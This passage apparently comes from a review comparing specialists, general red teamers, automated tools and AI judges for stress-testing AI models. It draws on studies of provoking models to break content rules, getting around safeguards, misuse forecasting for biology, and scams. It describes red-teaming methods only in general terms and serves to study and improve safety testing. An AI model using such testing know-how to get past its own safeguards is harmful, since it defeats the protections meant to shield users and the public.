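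Only the work on o1 clearly required a professional. Anyone with normal hearing might have noticed the voice problem, although a fraud investigator would have seen sooner how a criminal could use it.

When OpenAI tested DALL-E 3, testers with few instructions found gaps in how the system handled misleading images, self-harm and other subjects. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more requests modeled on some of the testers' requests, and used another GPT-4 program to check whether the system handled them properly. OpenAI could repeat these tests on later versions, so a specialist's idea can remain useful after the contract ends.

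Ahmad and colleagues concede that this kind of testing is expensive and can distress the testers. They also expect testers to need more expertise as models improve, because more sophisticated answers are harder to judge. That favors specialists over general testers for now, but models may eventually give answers that specialists can't judge either.

More than 400 outside testers and experts contributed over 9,000 hours to testing OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, according to CyberScoop. That averages about 22 hours each. Priorities included planning violent attacks, biological weapons and ways around the safeguards. The total doesn't separate threat assessors from people who are good at defeating filters, so it can't show how much of the work specialists did.

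Anthropic described four kinds of red teaming in 2024, including one that used experts in particular fields. Fortune (2024) reported that the expert red teaming covered serious trust and safety risks, national security, and risks specific to a region or language. One of the methods, which Anthropic calls Policy Vulnerability Testing, is qualitative and depends on experts, according to VentureBeat. Of all the companies' published categories, it is probably the closest to the work of a fraud investigator or child-protection specialist.

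Technical findings are easier to count than specialists' findings. The UK AI Security Institute used manual and automated attacks and gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product changes, others to enforcement changes or further training of the filters. Nobody has published a similar tally for specialists. Part of the reason may be that an engineer can resolve a report about a faulty filter in an afternoon, but can't do much with a specialist's judgment that a conversation is worrying until somebody turns it into a test.

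### Matched testers at Google DeepMind

The largest controlled comparison concerns people's identity rather than their profession. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people tried to make a Google model break its content rules, producing 8,360 conversations. Each tester's instructions specified details such as the rule to break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target by race, gender or both. Half the attacks on a group came from its own members and half from outsiders. Other people then read the conversations and judged whether the model had broken the rule.

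Group members were no better than outsiders at provoking the model, but they flagged more of the conversations about their own group. They flagged 45%, while the paper's figure for outsiders is 30% in the text and 39% in a table. The table also gives outsiders' rates as 41% for both hate speech and stereotypes, which can't average 39%, so there is at least one error. The true gap is probably nearer five percentage points than 15. The gap was statistically significant for hate speech (50% compared with 41%) but not for stereotypes (44% compared with 41%).

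The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. Members objected more often to indirect references and supposedly flattering stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more willing to excuse an answer because it contained a refusal or disclaimer, and to condemn the model for failing to contradict a user. The two groups noticed different things, as with the labeling gap in Chicago. Lived experience therefore seems to help more in judging answers than in attacking the model, though this is one study of one model.

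When two readers in the study by Weidinger and colleagues differed sharply, a third read the conversation and both readers' explanations before giving a verdict. A company could do the same when a threat assessor and an engineer disagree, instead of averaging their scores.

They then compared the topics raised by different groups of testers with those in conversations where real users had flagged a chatbot's behavior. Software sorted roughly 3,000 to 4,000 conversations from each source into 20 topics. The percentages below come from their counts for four of those topics.

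| Topic | Anthropic's testers | DEF CON contest | Weidinger and colleagues | Flagged by real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Crime and malicious use | 15% | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1% | 30% |

None of the tests closely resembled what users complained about. Users' complaints are a good guide to harm a chatbot does unprompted but a poor guide to misuse, because a scammer who gets a good love letter out of a chatbot has no reason to report it, and his victim never sees the conversation. The mismatch therefore doesn't show that red teamers spend too much time on crime. To check how well its tests reflect misuse, a company could compare them with the accounts its investigators have closed. If those accounts are full of staff reports and translated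 small talk while the tests are full of requests for bomb-making instructions, the testers need different advice.

### Where specialists go wrong

Some people who work alongside specialists are unimpressed by them. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who tested generative AI or did related work. More than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and only one was an outside expert, so most of what the study reports about specialists comes from their colleagues.

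One engineer who had worked on a therapy chatbot thought the psychologists advising on its training didn't understand how generative AI worked. Standard psychological questionnaires confused or annoyed people when they came from a chatbot, so the company shortened the questionnaires. Ren and colleagues warn that an expert's opinion can wrongly replace research on users, who may react quite differently to a machine than to a therapist.

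This warning is sensible, but the evidence is one engineer's account, and the psychologists might have told it differently. A questionnaire that works at full length may give wrong results when shortened, even if users prefer the short version. The company needed users to say what annoyed them and the psychologists to say what it could safely leave out.

Another possible remedy is field testing, in which ordinary people use a product in realistic conditions. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, propose using red teaming to discover failures and field testing to learn how common they are in regular use. Field testing would work well for a therapy chatbot but less well for fraud, because few fraudsters would volunteer.

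Ren and colleagues found that employers could also waste an expert's time. A crisis-management expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether it would repeat any of them. Software could have done much of this work. Two testers elsewhere said their bosses had hinted they should let the defending team win. Another interviewee thought red teamers who knew how developers had trained a model became predictable, because they looked for faults where the training suggested they would be.

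Of the 15 testers interviewed, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One researcher argued that experts in many fields would first have to supply examples and principles for the software to build on. OpenAI had already taken roughly this approach with DALL-E 3.

### What virologists expected of AI

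A specialist may understand a harm well and still misjudge how much AI adds to it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has tested this in biology.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed experts in biosecurity and biology along with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. They asked when AI would match a top team of virologists on a written test on troubleshooting virology experiments. Both groups badly underestimated the technology. Most of the 46 experts and 22 superforecasters expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

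In a later study, forecasters made the opposite mistake. The nonprofit Active Site ran an experiment in which beginners attempted laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. The experiment consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned the 153 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Before they knew the results, 77 forecasters predicted how many beginners in each group would complete all three core tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the forecasters' median predictions with the results.

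| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Prediction of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Prediction of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages represent about five people in one group and four in the other, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI. Today's models might also produce a different result.

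The virologists were furthest from the truth, mostly because they thought nearly a third of beginners would succeed with the internet alone. That mistake had little to do with AI, since their two predictions differ by ten percentage points, close to the superforecasters' eight. People who have done a job for years may forget how hard it was to learn. A fraud investigator who has seen hundreds of clumsy first attempts might judge beginners better, but nobody seems to have tested that.

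The difference between virologists and other forecasters could also be chance, since it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065) even on the prediction where virologists stood out most. Virologists also study viruses, not the people who might misuse them. So neither the two studies nor the 2019 ranking shows how well criminologists would forecast. But the two studies are a good reason to run an experiment, when the company can, rather than rely on an expert's estimate of how much AI helps an offender.

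### What trust and safety workers expected

Kelley and colleagues' workshops brought together people much closer to misuse. Google researchers ran five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025, each on a different field: child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. In every field, participants expected generative AI to help both attackers and defenders. They feared that attackers would benefit first, because AI makes attacks cheaper and lets less skilled people carry them out, while defenders were already short of money and staff.

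The specialists expected AI to disrupt their fields to different degrees. Child-safety workers feared that image generators would make their main defense, lists of known abuse images, obsolete. The anti-scam group expected to stay roughly evenly matched with fraudsters, since both sides already had sophisticated tools. Election specialists thought AI might make only a modest difference, partly because false claims already overwhelmed them.

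The hate and harassment group thought the existing system had failed but hoped that AI might one day understand difficult cases. Extremism specialists pointed out that an attack comes at the end of a long process that includes propaganda, recruitment and fundraising, and that AI could help or disrupt most of it.

Some participants believed AI would eventually handle coded language and cultural nuance, while others thought people would remain essential. One feared that once software could handle the obvious cases, managers would dismiss the people who understood the harder ones. Another wanted moderators to keep reviewing some easy cases, because that is how they learn the rules.

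Each field had only one workshop, so some of these differences may be due to who attended. The workshops also took place before AI agents became common. Still, the differences give a safety team reason to doubt that one general "misuse expert" could speak for all five fields, or that a method that works against scams will work against child abuse.

One child-safety worker described seeing AI-generated abuse images and recognizing the victim's face from pictures taken years earlier. The victim was now an adult. A filter might have correctly labeled the new images as AI-generated abuse without revealing that they victimized a real survivor again.

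### Could a model play the specialist?

A skeptic might accept all this and still see no reason to recruit anyone. Current models can draw on more of the published literature on crime than any criminologist could read. They can play a lonely widower or a scam-compound supervisor in dozens of languages, thousands of times a night, without the distress this work can cause people. A company can avoid the usual refusals by testing with versions of its models that lack the normal safeguards.

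Specialists who offer only published knowledge will find it hard to justify their fees. A company doesn't need a criminologist to explain routine activity theory, and a model could draft a crime script for voice-clone fraud from public reports in a minute. In the British study of fraud and cybercrime, GPT-4.1, now an old model, graded some aspects of an answer about as consistently as human experts did.

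Much of what mattered in the documented cases was not in any textbook, though. The Chicago experts recognized a particular house, and the workers from the scam compounds knew when one colleague handed a victim to another. A model can use such facts only after someone has given them to it. Field knowledge also goes stale, which limits the value of some specialists. A detective who retired in 2021 may have less information about today's scams than a model with access to the latest threat reports. The company would do better with someone who still sees cases or can call people who do.

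The law also restricts access to some knowledge. Child-protection organizations control who can use their lists of known abuse images, and police can't freely share case files. Better models won't remove these barriers, or the need for legal permission to test for illegal material.

Someone also has to answer for each decision. If a company decides not to tell the police about a user who later kills someone, a court may want to know who made that decision and why. A model can give reasons, but it can't lose a professional license or face a bereaved family. The company could make a manager responsible for the model's assessment, but a manager with no training in threat assessment would struggle to notice when it was wrong.

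No published study seems to have tested AI-simulated specialists against real ones in the seven professions. The closest evidence comes from Microsoft's experience with AI judges and the British grading study, both of which concern marking answers. Neither shows whether a model told to act as a fraud investigator would think of the same tests as a real one. The model might give the same advice whichever specialist it was told to simulate, since all its answers would draw on the same training.

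A company could test fairly cheaply whether fraud investigators are worth paying for this work. It could ask five of them, five ML red teamers and a model playing an investigator to write 50 test conversations each. It would set the tests aside for six months, then have outside reviewers, who wouldn't know who had written each test, compare them with the methods its investigators had since found in real fraud accounts. If the real investigators had anticipated methods that the model and the red teamers missed, the company would have a good reason to keep paying them. Otherwise, it could spend the money elsewhere.

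### Which tester for which task

In the table, strong evidence has clear results that are easy to check. Moderate evidence is a direct comparison or a substantial record with important limits. Weak evidence is mainly argument or a few people's accounts.

| Testing task | Who the evidence favors | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding security flaws in the software around a model | Security testers | Moderate: documented finds at Microsoft, but no comparison with other testers |
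| Measuring how often a known failure recurs | Automated red teaming | Strong: software can repeat a test far more often than people can |
| Spotting open hate speech or sexual content | AI judges | Moderate: experience across many Microsoft products, without published error rates |
| Interpreting coded or local language | People who know the community | Moderate: direct comparisons in Chicago and by Weidinger and colleagues, but one was tiny and the other found a small gap |
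| Provoking a model to attack a particular group | Neither its members nor outsiders | Moderate: one large study found no significant difference |
| Grading answers about fraud | AI judges, using scales that experts helped to write | Moderate: one study, with better agreement on some scales than others |
| Judging answers about medicine or weapons | Subject experts | Weak: Microsoft's experience with older models |
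| Deciding what a scam-filter test should contain | Fraud investigators or former insiders | Weak: insiders informed the romance-scam test, but nobody compared it with one that engineers had designed alone |
| Finding known abuse images in training data | Software with child-protection organizations' lists | Strong: outside experts confirmed matches in LAION-5B |
| Testing replies to people in distress | Clinicians to write the tests, ordinary users to check them | Weak: practitioners' accounts, including a single engineer's |
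| Estimating how much AI helps an offender | An experiment, not a forecast | Moderate: experts misjudged AI in two studies, both about biology |
| Deciding whether a user may be dangerous | Threat assessors | Weak: no test on chatbot users whose later behavior is known |
| Foreseeing new kinds of misuse | Nobody yet | Weak: no study has compared specialists' forecasts with engineers' |
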